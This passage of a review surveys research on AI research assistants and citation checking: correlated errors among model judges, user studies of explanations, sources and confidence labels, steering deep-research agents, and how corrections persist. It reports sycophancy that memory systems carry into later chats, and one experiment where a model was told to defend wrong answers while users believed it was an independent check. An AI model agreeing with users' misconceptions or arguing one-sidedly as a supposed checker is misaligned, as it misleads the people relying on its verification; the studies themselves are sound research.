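Between these points, the software must follow rules meant to keep claims from changing unnoticed. It freezes the list of claims before any tool runs. Each tool starts from the frozen wording, never from another tool's version, and the software translates what each tool checked back into plain language. If a claim has two readings and only one might be true, the software checks both.

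Eigner and colleagues tried this on the claim that the largest value of *xe*^(−*x*), for *x* ≥ 0, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679. The software refuted the reading "exactly 0.37", proved the reading "0.37 after rounding", and left the author to choose between them.

For the claim "Addiction is rare in patients given opioids", the software might check one reading about short hospital stays and another about long-term use at home. The letter would support only the first. At the second decision point, a researcher writing about chronic pain would see that the supported reading isn't the one they need. They could more easily miss this if the software gave a single verdict of "partly supported".

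The framework is almost untested. The trial covered two mathematical claims and stopped before the audit, so it never reached the last two decisions. Eigner and colleagues haven't measured how many errors the framework catches or how long it takes. They suggest that people concentrate on claims where the tools disagree or the software found two readings. They acknowledge that a claim every tool misreads in the same way would show no sign of a problem. Their own setup carries this risk because one AI wrote the instructions for all the tools, translated them back, and would also have done the audit.

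### Whether a second checker helps

An obvious remedy is to use a different model, or several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The judges tended to make mistakes on the same items, with an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

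*n*_eff = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Nine judges therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones. On the main dataset, their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The tests deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so accuracy on ordinary citations may be higher.

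*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result: ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Using models from different families didn't remove the shared errors, though it may reduce them somewhat. Errors correlated at 0.36–0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

In the report with 20 bad citations, one judge with GPT-5.4-mini's error rates would miss 2.8 of them. Two such judges would both miss only 0.4 if their errors were independent, but 1.3 if their errors correlated as strongly as those in Kohli's panel. A researcher who checked every citation that either judge flagged would face about 49 false alarms, instead of 33 with one judge.

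Kohli's results suggest that agreement between AI systems is some evidence that they have read a claim correctly. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% overall. Their agreement is still much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would be. Eigner and colleagues say that such agreement is no evidence at all, which seems too strong.

A check that uses a different kind of evidence may add more than another model would. A database lookup doesn't share a model's misreadings, though it can only confirm that the paper exists. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that this kind of check may help mainly in the few cases where one vote decides the outcome, and that average measures of independence don't capture this benefit.

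Another option is to have the judge look for objections to a claim instead of support. It then has to consider what the claim leaves out and can't stop at the first passage that fits. The sceptical search in SmoothScore does this within the cited documents, and Singha Roy and colleagues tell the model that finding no objection is a common and correct result, so that it doesn't invent one. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a system that also follows citations to rebuttals and later studies. Such a search could lead from the opioid letter to the 2017 analysis of how other authors had misused it.

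A model prompted to look for citation errors can still misread a passage, but it returns the passage along with its objection. If a claim is about patients at home and the passage contains the word "hospitalized", a researcher can see the mismatch in a few seconds. Dismissing a false objection takes about as long.

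## Experiments on how readers use citations, passages and explanations

People have to judge a research assistant's claims from what it shows them on the screen. Some tools show a link to the whole source, others a few passages from it, and others a model's explanation of why the claim is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, gave each format to a separate group of people and planted errors for them to find.

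### Three ways to check an answer

The 162 participants were members of the American public recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each checked 15 answers that an AI had extracted from three popular-science articles about threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The team made these by asking the same model for plausible but incorrect answers, then editing them to match the correct ones in format and detail.

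One article described an attempt to protect the capercaillie, a large Scottish grouse, by feeding its predators. The correct answer for "main finding" was that the feeding cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

A button beside each answer opened the evidence. One group saw the full article, which they could search. Another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the last group saw a language model's explanation.

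| Evidence shown | Average time | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 4.1 |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 4.3 |
| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 5.4 |

The times cover only correct judgements, which people made 45% faster with explanations than with the full article. The differences in accuracy between the groups weren't statistically significant. If the table reported only time and accuracy, explanations would look like the best choice for a busy researcher.

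### The errors that overall accuracy hides

Accuracy combines accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of correct answers that people accept, and *d* the share of wrong answers that they catch. With 30% of the answers wrong,

accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*d*

acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *a*:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3(2*d* − 1)

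For the explanation group, the left side is 80.8% − 86.5%, or −5.7%. That makes *d* about 40%, so these participants missed most of the errors. The same calculation gives a *d* of about 74% for the full-article group and 81% for the passages group. The next table applies these results to 100 answers, 30 of them wrong.

| Evidence shown | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Time for 100 answers |
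|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 22 | 8 | 6 | 76 minutes |
| Three passages | 24 | 6 | 11 | 55 minutes |
| Explanation | 12 | 18 | 1 | 42 minutes |

Compared with passages, explanations save 13 minutes and let 12 more errors through.

These figures are calculated from published averages, including the 30% share of wrong answers. If the true share in a group was 27% or 33%, its detection rate would change by less than four percentage points. Irons and colleagues also analysed the wrong answers separately, and their results are consistent with these figures. The explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups, and the gap was larger with the passages group than with the full-article group. The difference between 74% and 81% is less certain.

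The explanation group's overall accuracy was close to the other groups' because it accepted 98% of the correct answers, compared with 91% for the full-article group and 84% for the passage group. How much this makes up for missed errors depends on how many answers are wrong. If only 10% had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the highest accuracy, at 92%, despite missing 60% of the errors. If half had been wrong, its accuracy would have been 69%, compared with 82% for each of the other two groups.

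A single accuracy score also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. A researcher who rejects a correct answer loses a few minutes looking it up, but one who accepts a wrong answer may publish it.

Participants in the explanation group seem not to have noticed the problem. Their average confidence was 4.2 out of 5, almost the same as in the other groups, and they rated their evidence as more useful than the full-article group did. They also put more trust in the AI whose answers they were supposed to be checking, although they didn't trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

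The three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with an explanation. They were also more accurate than those with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to check a summary, which could be why the passages group rejected so many correct answers. The team added the comparison between answer types after the main analysis, so it needs to be repeated.

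### Explanations that argued for the answer

The CSIRO result is weaker evidence against rationales in general than it appears. The team instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Sometimes the model explained why an answer was wrong instead, and the team kept those explanations. The explanations may therefore have pointed out some of the errors that participants caught.

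Participants didn't know about these instructions. They read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the explanations came from the same model, which had been instructed to defend its answers. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when they receive one side of an argument and think it is an independent check.

A model that tried to judge each answer honestly would probably have helped more, since the model judges tested on the constructed report caught most of its bad citations. Its explanations would have been right more often, but people might still have followed the wrong ones. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people checking facts were more likely to accept a false claim if a model's explanation supported it.

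They suggest testing explanations that present the case for and against a claim without choosing a side. For a claim that cites the opioid letter, the case against would include the fact that all its patients were in hospital, so a reader would see that limitation without looking for it. In earlier experiments on checking claims, two-sided explanations showed promise for reducing overreliance but didn't eliminate it. The guidance panel that Nogueira and colleagues propose could present its rationales this way.

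Irons and colleagues explain their results with a distinction from research on automation. Software that gathers information usually helps people perform a task, but software that also recommends a decision makes them less likely to notice its mistakes. The passages only provided information, while the explanations came with a recommendation.

### Adding sources to an explanation

Many chatbots show an explanation and a list of sources together. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the two separately and together. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Answers included a paragraph of supporting detail written by ChatGPT, three links, both or neither.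 The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the team chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its correct ones. Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Sources made people more likely to accept a correct answer and less likely to accept a wrong one, but adding an explanation cancelled most of the reduction in people accepting wrong answers.

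The best version again depends on how often the AI is wrong. At Theta's error rate, people shown only sources gave slightly more correct answers than people shown both sources and an explanation. By these figures, showing both would produce more correct answers if fewer than about 43% of the AI's answers were wrong, although people would still accept more of its wrong answers than with sources alone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest putting the sources above the explanation so that people pay more attention to the sources.

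People agreed with wrong answers less often when ChatGPT's explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it didn't (83.3%). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The contradictions occurred by chance and affected only three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Still, about 70% agreement is high when the explanation itself contains the information that refutes the answer.

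### How often people look at the sources

Irons and colleagues excluded data from people who had hardly opened the evidence, so their results describe only readers who looked at it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and only 45 clicked one every time they could. Two other studies recorded similar behaviour. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had people ask a chatbot their own questions and tracked whether they hovered over its citations, which displayed the web address. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, had students use nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity.

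| Study | Participants | What counted as looking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 197 people who saw citations | Mouse over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 people | Click on at least one link | 22–28% of answers with links |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 undergraduates | Mouse over a reference | about 22% for ChatGPT, less for the others |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 undergraduates | Click on a reference | about 12% for ChatGPT |

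The definitions differ too much to rank the studies, but people ignored most citations in every study. Ouyang and Narechania asked the students to judge each answer's accuracy, without mentioning references. The students still opened few references, and their satisfaction with most of the systems was above 4 out of 5. With 12 students, the percentages for individual chatbots could easily be far off.

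People may check sources more when somebody is watching. Kim and colleagues first ran a smaller study in which 16 people thought aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. They clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, compared with about 26% in the online experiment. The tasks also differed, since participants in the smaller study could hold a whole conversation. The researchers who thought aloud in Gautam and colleagues' study may also check less when they are alone.

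Logs from a real research assistant avoid this problem. Haddad and colleagues found that Scholar QA users were 27% more likely to open the evidence behind a citation on their fourth query than on their first. This is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how common checking was. Over the same span of queries, users of Asta's separate paper-search tool became 24% less likely to click through to a paper, apparently because the summaries gave them enough information.

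The median Scholar QA session lasted eight minutes, and a report took about two minutes to arrive. If checking a citation takes five minutes, that leaves time to check one. But half of the users returned to an earlier report, and the logs don't record what users read outside Asta.

People who clicked on a source usually still accepted Theta's wrong answers, although the linked pages were mostly accurate. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources and didn't click. People chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway, so clicking may not explain the whole difference.

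### Trust in an unread citation

People can trust an answer more because it has a citation, without reading the source. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five, depending on the group. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five could be due to chance.

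The model alone wrote the answers. The software then searched Google for the text of each answer and cited the top results. For some participants, it replaced these citations with random web addresses it had found for other people's questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about cooking.

According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is thin. After adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics, trust was 0.39 points higher with citations from the search than with no citations. The increase was 0.27 points smaller with random citations, leaving a difference of about 0.13 points that could easily be due to chance. When people looked at the random addresses, their average trust was 7.55, slightly below the average for answers without citations.

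Participants who looked at citations also gave lower ratings. Ding and colleagues interpret this correlation mainly as distrust leading people to check. Looking could also have reduced trust, at least where the address was plainly irrelevant. But people who had discovered a random citation didn't rate the chatbot's next answers any lower, so the discovery didn't change their general opinion of the chatbot.

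A random address is also the easiest kind of bad citation to spot. The opioid letter's web address is at a respected medical journal, so readers who saw it would have no reason to read further.

### Confidence labels

A confidence label might help readers when a tool sounds equally sure of every answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels and other cues on 5,151 American AI users. Each person studied a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with cautious or confident wording, or nothing.

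The confidence labels were unrelated to whether the answers were correct, but people still rated answers labelled high-confidence as more accurate (3.77 out of 5) than those labelled low-confidence (3.62). Actual correctness made almost the same difference, with correct answers rated 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. One wrong answer recommended starting the blood-pressure drug at five times the correct dose.

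All of these effects were small, and the indicators often did no better than showing nothing. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, except that high confidence made it fall further when the answer was wrong. The study measured people's impressions of a screenshot, which they couldn't click on, so it can't show whether a label would change what they check or accept.

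Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users and found that they disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer is right, others as the proportion of the answer that is right or that comes from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Warren and colleagues suggest telling users what the score measures and connecting it to the evidence.

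### Coloured underlines for quotes

A label on each quote has a clearer meaning than a score for the whole answer. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares every quote in an AI's answer with the source document and underlines it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one and red for a weak one. Clicking a quote opens the source at the right place. The team tested the system with 26 creative professionals, including journalists and documentary makers, who used the AI to develop stories about climate change. Each person also worked with a version that had only numbered citations.

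Most of the warnings were correct. Of the 1,340 quotes the AI produced, 84 had yellow or red underlines, and 79 of those were faulty. The AI had invented 37 of them, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. The team didn't review the green quotes, so the number of faults the system missed is unknown.

Each participant hovered over citations and quotes about 21 times with the underlines and three or four times without them. This comparison overstates the new design's benefit, because the plain version had no interactive quotes to hover over. Nearly 95% of the hovers in the new version were over underlines. The whole group hovered over the numbered citations only about 30 times, compared with about 90 in the plain version, so people looked at those citations less. They did focus on the right quotes, hovering over each yellow or red underline more often than each green one.

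Hovering led to little extra reading. The abstract reports that people viewed more sources, but the average rose only from 1.8 to 2.6 documents per person, which could be chance. Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether people removed the faulty quotes, so it's unclear whether the higher trust was justified.

A green underline shows only that the quoted words are in the document, so a reader who takes green to mean "supported" could accept a claim that the quote doesn't establish.

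### When the readers are researchers

Most of these participants were members of the public with no stake in the answers. Researchers have their reputations at stake and know how papers work, so they might check more carefully and be harder to persuade. The best evidence on this comes from the 26 scientists and engineers at NASA who tested *PaperTrail*, which shows which claims in a model's answers have support in the papers and which claims from the papers the answers leave out. They had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks, which involved editing a 300-word AI draft about papers on Mars missions. They used PaperTrail for one task and ordinary source citations for the other.

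Trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary citations. The amount of editing differed little. On a scale where 1 means an untouched draft, final texts averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. Participants blamed time pressure more than anything else, and they found PaperTrail harder to use.

PaperTrail lowered trust, perhaps because it drew attention to unsupported claims and omissions. The coloured underlines raised it, perhaps because about 94% of the underlined quotes were green and the creative professionals therefore saw mostly reassuring marks. A change in trust is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how good the answers were.

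The NASA result is based on a count of changed words, so it doesn't show that the researchers left errors in the text. Deleting one false number scores about the same as replacing one adjective, and a draft that needed few changes would score high however carefully someone had read it. The study also excluded anyone who knew the papers well. Its participants were experienced researchers working outside their own specialty, as many researchers do when they ask an AI for a literature review.

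The CSIRO experiment would need repeating with researchers and full scientific papers. Its articles were short enough for people to find an answer in under a minute. In a long paper, passages would probably save much more time, but three paragraphs would also be more likely to leave out a limitation stated elsewhere. A tool could reduce that risk by showing the description of the patients or the methods next to the passage that matches the claim.

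## Correcting a research assistant while it works

A researcher who finds an unsupported claim still has to get it fixed. Most deep-research agents take a question at the start and comments at the end, with little input in between, but newer tools let the researcher step in during planning, searching or writing. The effects of a correction and how long they last depend on the stage at which the researcher makes it.

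| What the researcher does | What the system changes | Does the change outlast the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the plan | The steps the agent carries out from then on | Yes, if the tool saves the plan with the project |
| Excludes a source | The material that later steps can use | Only if the tool keeps a list of exclusions, since a new search could bring the source back |
| Corrects a claim | One passage of the report | As long as later revisions leave the passage alone |
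| Rates an answer | Usually nothing in the current report | Yes, if developers use the ratings to train or redesign the system, and then for every user |

An assistant with long-term memory can also turn any of these corrections into a standing instruction.

### A plan that the researcher and the agent share

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) describe a research assistant that works inside a text document. They first interviewed nine doctoral students, who wanted help with literature searches but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said of reading and tinkering that "the process is as helpful as the final result".

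To start, a researcher highlights a question in their project notes. The agent reads it together with the rest of the document and offers several plans. The researcher picks one, which appears as a bulleted list, and the two then work through it:

1. The researcher edits, adds or deletes steps like ordinary bullet points, and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves.
2. The agent runs the whole plan or stops after each step. It also pauses when it reaches a step that belongs to the researcher.
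3. The researcher opens a step's results in a side panel. After a literature search, they can delete irrelevant papers and add missing ones from Semantic Scholar.
4. Later steps use the corrected results. If an edit means that the rest of the plan no longer makes sense, the agent replaces the remaining steps.

A researcher who knew the history of the 1980 opioid letter could remove it from the search results before the agent wrote anything about addiction. The deletion applies only to those results, so running the search again might bring the letter back.

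In late 2024, 16 researchers in computer science and related fields tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface for about 25 minutes each. Both interfaces used the same GPT-4o agent and search tools, and the researchers worked on unfinished questions from their own projects.

| Measure | Chat | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer (median, 1–5) | 3 | 4 |
| Easy to use (median, 1–5) | 4.5 | 4 |
| Useful overall (median, 1–5) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
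| Time spent reading results | 54.1% | 33.6% |
| Time spent editing results or doing one's own steps | 3.1% | 15.2% |

The differences in steering and in both uses of time were statistically significant. Nobody rated Cocoa as harder to steer than chat. People corrected the agent far more when they could do it directly, but they didn't find the results more useful. The study is evidence that Cocoa gives people more control, but it didn't measure whether the answers or citations were right. It also can't show which feature made the difference, because the chat interface had no editable plan, side panel or pauses. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they could have tested versions of Cocoa with single features removed.

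Participants accepted most of what the agent proposed. Of 86 completed steps, they edited 28 (32.6%) and reassigned 15. On average, each step returned 12.9 items, such as papers or topics, and participants deleted 2.1 of them. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the search was reasonably precise. It could also mean that people in a short session didn't examine every item.

Some participants ran the agent one step at a time so that an early mistake wouldn't affect later steps. Others let the agent continue while they checked its earlier work, since they could still change it.

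Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. In the lab, most had given every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly for lack of time. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, including close reading, experiments and developing arguments. One often kept the last step, about what was new in the project, because "no one has [done it] before so I don't trust the agent". Another no longer needed to repeat a search once they had approved its papers, and worked only on the next step.

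The agent used earlier plans to write new ones, but nothing on the screen showed this, and one participant couldn't tell whether it was happening. An old instruction could influence new work without the researcher noticing. Another participant felt "more faith that I was getting a good coverage of the field", but nobody measured the coverage.

### Steering a deep-research agent

Cocoa's agent works from a plan that the user has seen, but many deep-research agents choose each step as they go, which makes them harder to follow. *InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent of this kind that the user can interrupt at any time. A graph beside the chat connects each of the agent's notes to the pages it came from, and a third panel shows each source's text.

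In one demonstration, a user asks for the founders of companies in a start-up programme, and the agent begins looking up companies that don't exist. The user stops the agent, selects the official list of companies, quotes it in a message and tells the agent to follow it. Users can also select a sentence and have a second agent trace it back through the notes to the original page.

A long search produces more text than the model can handle well, so the system replaces older material with pointers to the full text. When a new phase begins, it keeps the user's messages and the agent's progress summaries in full. The user's correction therefore stays in the model's input, but so would a mistake in a progress summary. Of the 15 people who tested the system, one wanted to delete parts of this earlier material and another wanted to edit it directly.

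The 15 testers, all frequent users of deep-research tools, gave the system an average of 4.4 out of 5 for steering and 4.8 for showing what the agent was doing. Pan and colleagues didn't compare it with another system, and the ratings give little evidence of whether the reports improved.

Other systems need less of the user's attention. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system for scientific research that pauses between rounds of work so the scientist can accept a proposed hypothesis, edit it, ask for a different one or write their own. This takes less time than supervising every search, but a mistake made during a round can go uncorrected until the round ends.

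*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers to choose changes to a report before the agent wrote it. Over five weeks, 19 computer science researchers used a version of Scholar QA that proposed up to eight changes for each question, such as adding a section on datasets. They ticked the changes they wanted, then judged whether the system had made them in the report. The system was better at carrying out changes than at predicting which ones people would want. Researchers most often rejected a proposal because it narrowed the topic too much.

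A user can't tell how their input affects a report just by watching the searches. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) changed one fact about the user, kept everything else the same, and let agents work without further input. The agents investigated broadly similar questions, but their final recommendations differed more clearly than their searches did. A researcher who mentions a favourite theory at the start could see balanced searches and still receive a conclusion tailored to that theory.

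### What Asta's users ask for

The Asta Interaction Dataset contains data on ordinary use of Scholar QA and Asta's paper search by people who agreed to share it. Haddad and colleagues released 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks and other actions, dating from February to August 2025.

Scholar QA users opened the evidence behind citations more often as they gained experience, but they rarely went on to the papers. They followed at least one link to a paper's page in 5.5% of the reports that a model judge rated high quality, and in 3.8% of those it rated low quality. Users can also read excerpts from the sources without leaving the report, so these figures may understate how often they checked citations.

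Among Scholar QA's users, 50.5% returned to an earlier report, as did 42.1% of paper-search users, with a median gap of four to six hours. An uncorrected error can therefore mislead the same person more than once, so a correction is worth saving in the report itself.

Some users tried to correct a report by asking again. About 19% of Scholar QA's users submitted a near-duplicate of an earlier question, usually within 16 minutes and often with an added instruction about format or language. Scholar QA didn't accept follow-up requests at the time, so these users had to start a new report.

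Users often wrote feedback as if it were the next message in a conversation. One wrote "I need to add a historical component", and another "too dense. I wanted bullet points". A third complained that the report left out key details from a particular 2013 paper. These users seem to have expected the system to revise the report, but their comments could only help improve later versions of the software.

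Ratings would also be a weak basis for training. Users left a thumbs up or down on fewer than 2% of reports, and those who did may not be typical. Haddad and colleagues use clicks on paper links as their measure of success, because clicks are more common and better predict whether someone will return. For citations, though, a click is ambiguous, because a researcher might open a paper if the claim looks useful or if it looks wrong.

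### Four ways to report an error

The designers of a tool that accepts corrections have to decide how much to ask of the person making them. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (2026), Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues at the University of Florida compared four feedback formats for checking written descriptions of short videos. The task didn't involve citations, and nobody has tested whether the results apply to them.

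Each of 136 participants used one format to review up to 100 descriptions in 30 minutes. Half of the descriptions contained errors. The team then trained two models with each kind of feedback and tested whether they could tell accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones. The examples below correct the description "Person carries bags of books up the stairs".

| Feedback format | Example | Accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy of Video-LLaVA |
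|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | No | 80% | 65% |
| Mark the wrong words | bags of books | 80% | 57% |
| Replace the wrong words | paper towels | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | Person carries paper towels up the stairs | 90% | 75% |

Yes-or-no answers took the least time, followed by marking words. The two formats that involved typing took the longest, and their times did not differ significantly overall.

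The team scored feedback by the share of a description's parts (such as subject, action and object) that the participant handled correctly. Free text scored best overall. In the last quarter of the session, however, people writing free text worked faster, and their scores fell below those for marking and replacing words. A researcher checking a long list of citations might tire in the same way, so free text may suit a few difficult cases better than a hundred routine ones.

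The accuracy figures are much less certain than the results about people, because the team tested the models on only ten videos and included a person's feedback on the description in the prompt. A model could therefore do well by repeating that person's verdict instead of examining the video, which would be a serious fault in a citation checker.

To save people's time, the team also had Llama 3 expand brief feedback into full sentences. When people had supplied the right words, this raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68.4% to 81.7%. But accuracy fell by 38.9 percentage points when they had only answered yes or no, because Llama 3 invented plausible but often wrong details. A research assistant that expanded a bare "no" into a detailed rule might also get the details wrong.

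### One correction, used in three ways

Suppose an assistant writes "Addiction is rare in patients who take opioids for chronic pain" and cites the 1980 letter. The researcher marks the citation as too broad and adds "hospital patients only". The system could use this correction in three ways.

| Use | What the system does | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Local edit | Rewrites the claim as "Four documented cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients who received narcotics" | One sentence |
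| Project rule | Stores "Name the patients' setting when citing an addiction rate" | Later work on the project |
| Training signal | Records that the researcher preferred the narrow sentence to the broad one | Everyone who uses the next version |

A local edit is the easiest correction to check and undo, but it doesn't prevent the same mistake on the next page. It can also damage other parts of the report, and repeated requests make this worse. Chen and colleagues found that Perplexity's agent made 90% of the requested changes after the first round of feedback. After the third round, only 66% of all the changes requested so far were still in place. Agents did less damage when they received several requests together.

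A separate editing model also helped preserve earlier content, cutting the share that OpenAI's agent damaged from 29.6% to 10.7%. But the share of cited claims with support fell by 30.4 percentage points with the editing model, compared with 22.2 points when the agent made the revision itself. The feedback in these tests came from a model, not from people. A safer tool would let the agent change only the marked sentence, and a revision ledger could show the researcher any other changes.

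A project rule saves the researcher from repeating the correction, but the system has to infer the rule. "Too broad" could mean that the assistant should always name the setting, cite the letter only for hospital patients, or stop citing it. The last rule would not work for a review of how other authors had misused the letter. The researcher should therefore see the proposed wording before the system saves it.

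People aren't always good at writing such rules either. Researchers using Balepur and colleagues' system accepted 74% of its proposals when it based them on rules the researchers had written, 82% when it had only the question, and 86% when it used their past choices. General rules may leave out the circumstances in which a person would apply them.

Rules also go out of date. Five months later, 18 of the researchers chose again for four of their earlier questions. Their new choices matched the old ones at 0.67, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. Individual scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.95. One person had asked for basic definitions to suit a particular audience, but no longer wanted them when reading the report alone. A rule about what a source covers, such as the letter's hospital patients, should last longer than a rule about style, because the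 source won't change. Storing the reason and the original example with each rule would help the researcher tell the two kinds of rule apart.

All of this assumes that the researcher is right. Suppose the assistant correctly cites the 2024 review's estimate that 9.3% of patients with chronic non-cancer pain have opioid dependence or use disorder. The researcher misreads "non-cancer" as "cancer" and marks the claim as too broad. An assistant that follows this correction would change the population to "patients with cancer pain". If it changes only that sentence, the result is one false claim with a citation that contradicts it.

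If a researcher's correction is wrong and the system saves it as a fact about the review, the mistake spreads to later chats. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) calls this persistent sycophancy. The agent writes down a claim it accepted from the user, then relies on that note in a later chat without access to the original conversation. By then the researcher may also have forgotten where the claim came from.

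Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured how memory affects agreement with mistaken users. They tested three memory systems with five families of models, using conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception about science, medicine or morality. Memory increased agreement with the misconception in every condition. The rate was up to 40% higher than when the model could read the conversation itself. This seems to be mainly because the memory systems saved short extracts of what the user had said and dropped the context that corrected it. Three simple changes to one memory system greatly reduced the problem without making the system worse at recalling facts.

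*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) argues that a system has to decide what role a remembered item should play, such as evidence, background or a personal preference. "This researcher wants the patient group named" is a preference, and the assistant can follow it. But "The 2024 review covers cancer patients" is a claim about a source, so before saving it, the assistant should show the researcher the review's title and ask whether they still want the change.

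A training signal reaches the most people and keeps the least of the original context. In preference training like GopherCite's, the reward model learns from which sentence the person chose. Suppose that people choose the narrower of two sentences 80% of the time, and that the reward model can't tell when they are right. It will then score the narrower sentence higher by

ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

in every such comparison, including those where the source supports the broader sentence. The assistant would learn to narrow claims that were already accurate. Balepur and colleagues also warn that training a system on users' choices could reinforce what they already believe.

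With enough users, one person's misreading of "non-cancer" would have little effect on training, but a widespread misconception would still affect it. Most authors who cited the opioid letter took it as evidence that addiction was rare, so as raters they might well have preferred the broad sentence. Developers could reduce this risk by checking each correction against the source passage before training on it, and setting aside those the passage contradicts.

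## How much checking people hand over in peer review and systematic reviews

Few people have time to check every citation, so they have to decide which checks to do themselves and which to leave to software. Peer reviewers make that decision in private and under few rules, so the best evidence about them is what they say they want. Systematic reviewers follow a written protocol, so researchers can measure what happens when software takes over a step.

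### What peer reviewers would delegate

Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 peer reviewers and surveyed 203 about checking the citations in manuscripts. Most worked in human–computer interaction or AI. The survey asked how much of this checking they would give to generative AI, and offered five levels:

1. The reviewer does all the checking.
2. AI finds information, such as the source, and the reviewer evaluates it.
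3. AI flags possible problems, and the reviewer makes the final judgement.
4. AI does the first check and writes a report, which the reviewer audits and refines.
5. AI does all the checking.

Respondents chose a level for each of seven types of citation, and fewer than 10% chose full delegation. The table compares the other six types with background citations, which credit earlier work or suggest further reading. A figure of 2 means the odds of a higher answer were twice those for background citations, and 0.5 means they were half.

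| What the citation provides | Importance to the reviewer | AI autonomy wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A method the author used | 4.8 | 0.55 |
| Data for a comparison | 4.1 | 0.69 (could be chance) |
| Other relevant work | 3.7 | 0.90 (could be chance) |
| A theory the author applied | 2.3 | 0.47 |
| Data for another purpose | 1.6 | 1.15 (could be chance) |
| A work the author criticises | 1.3 (could be chance) | 0.54 |

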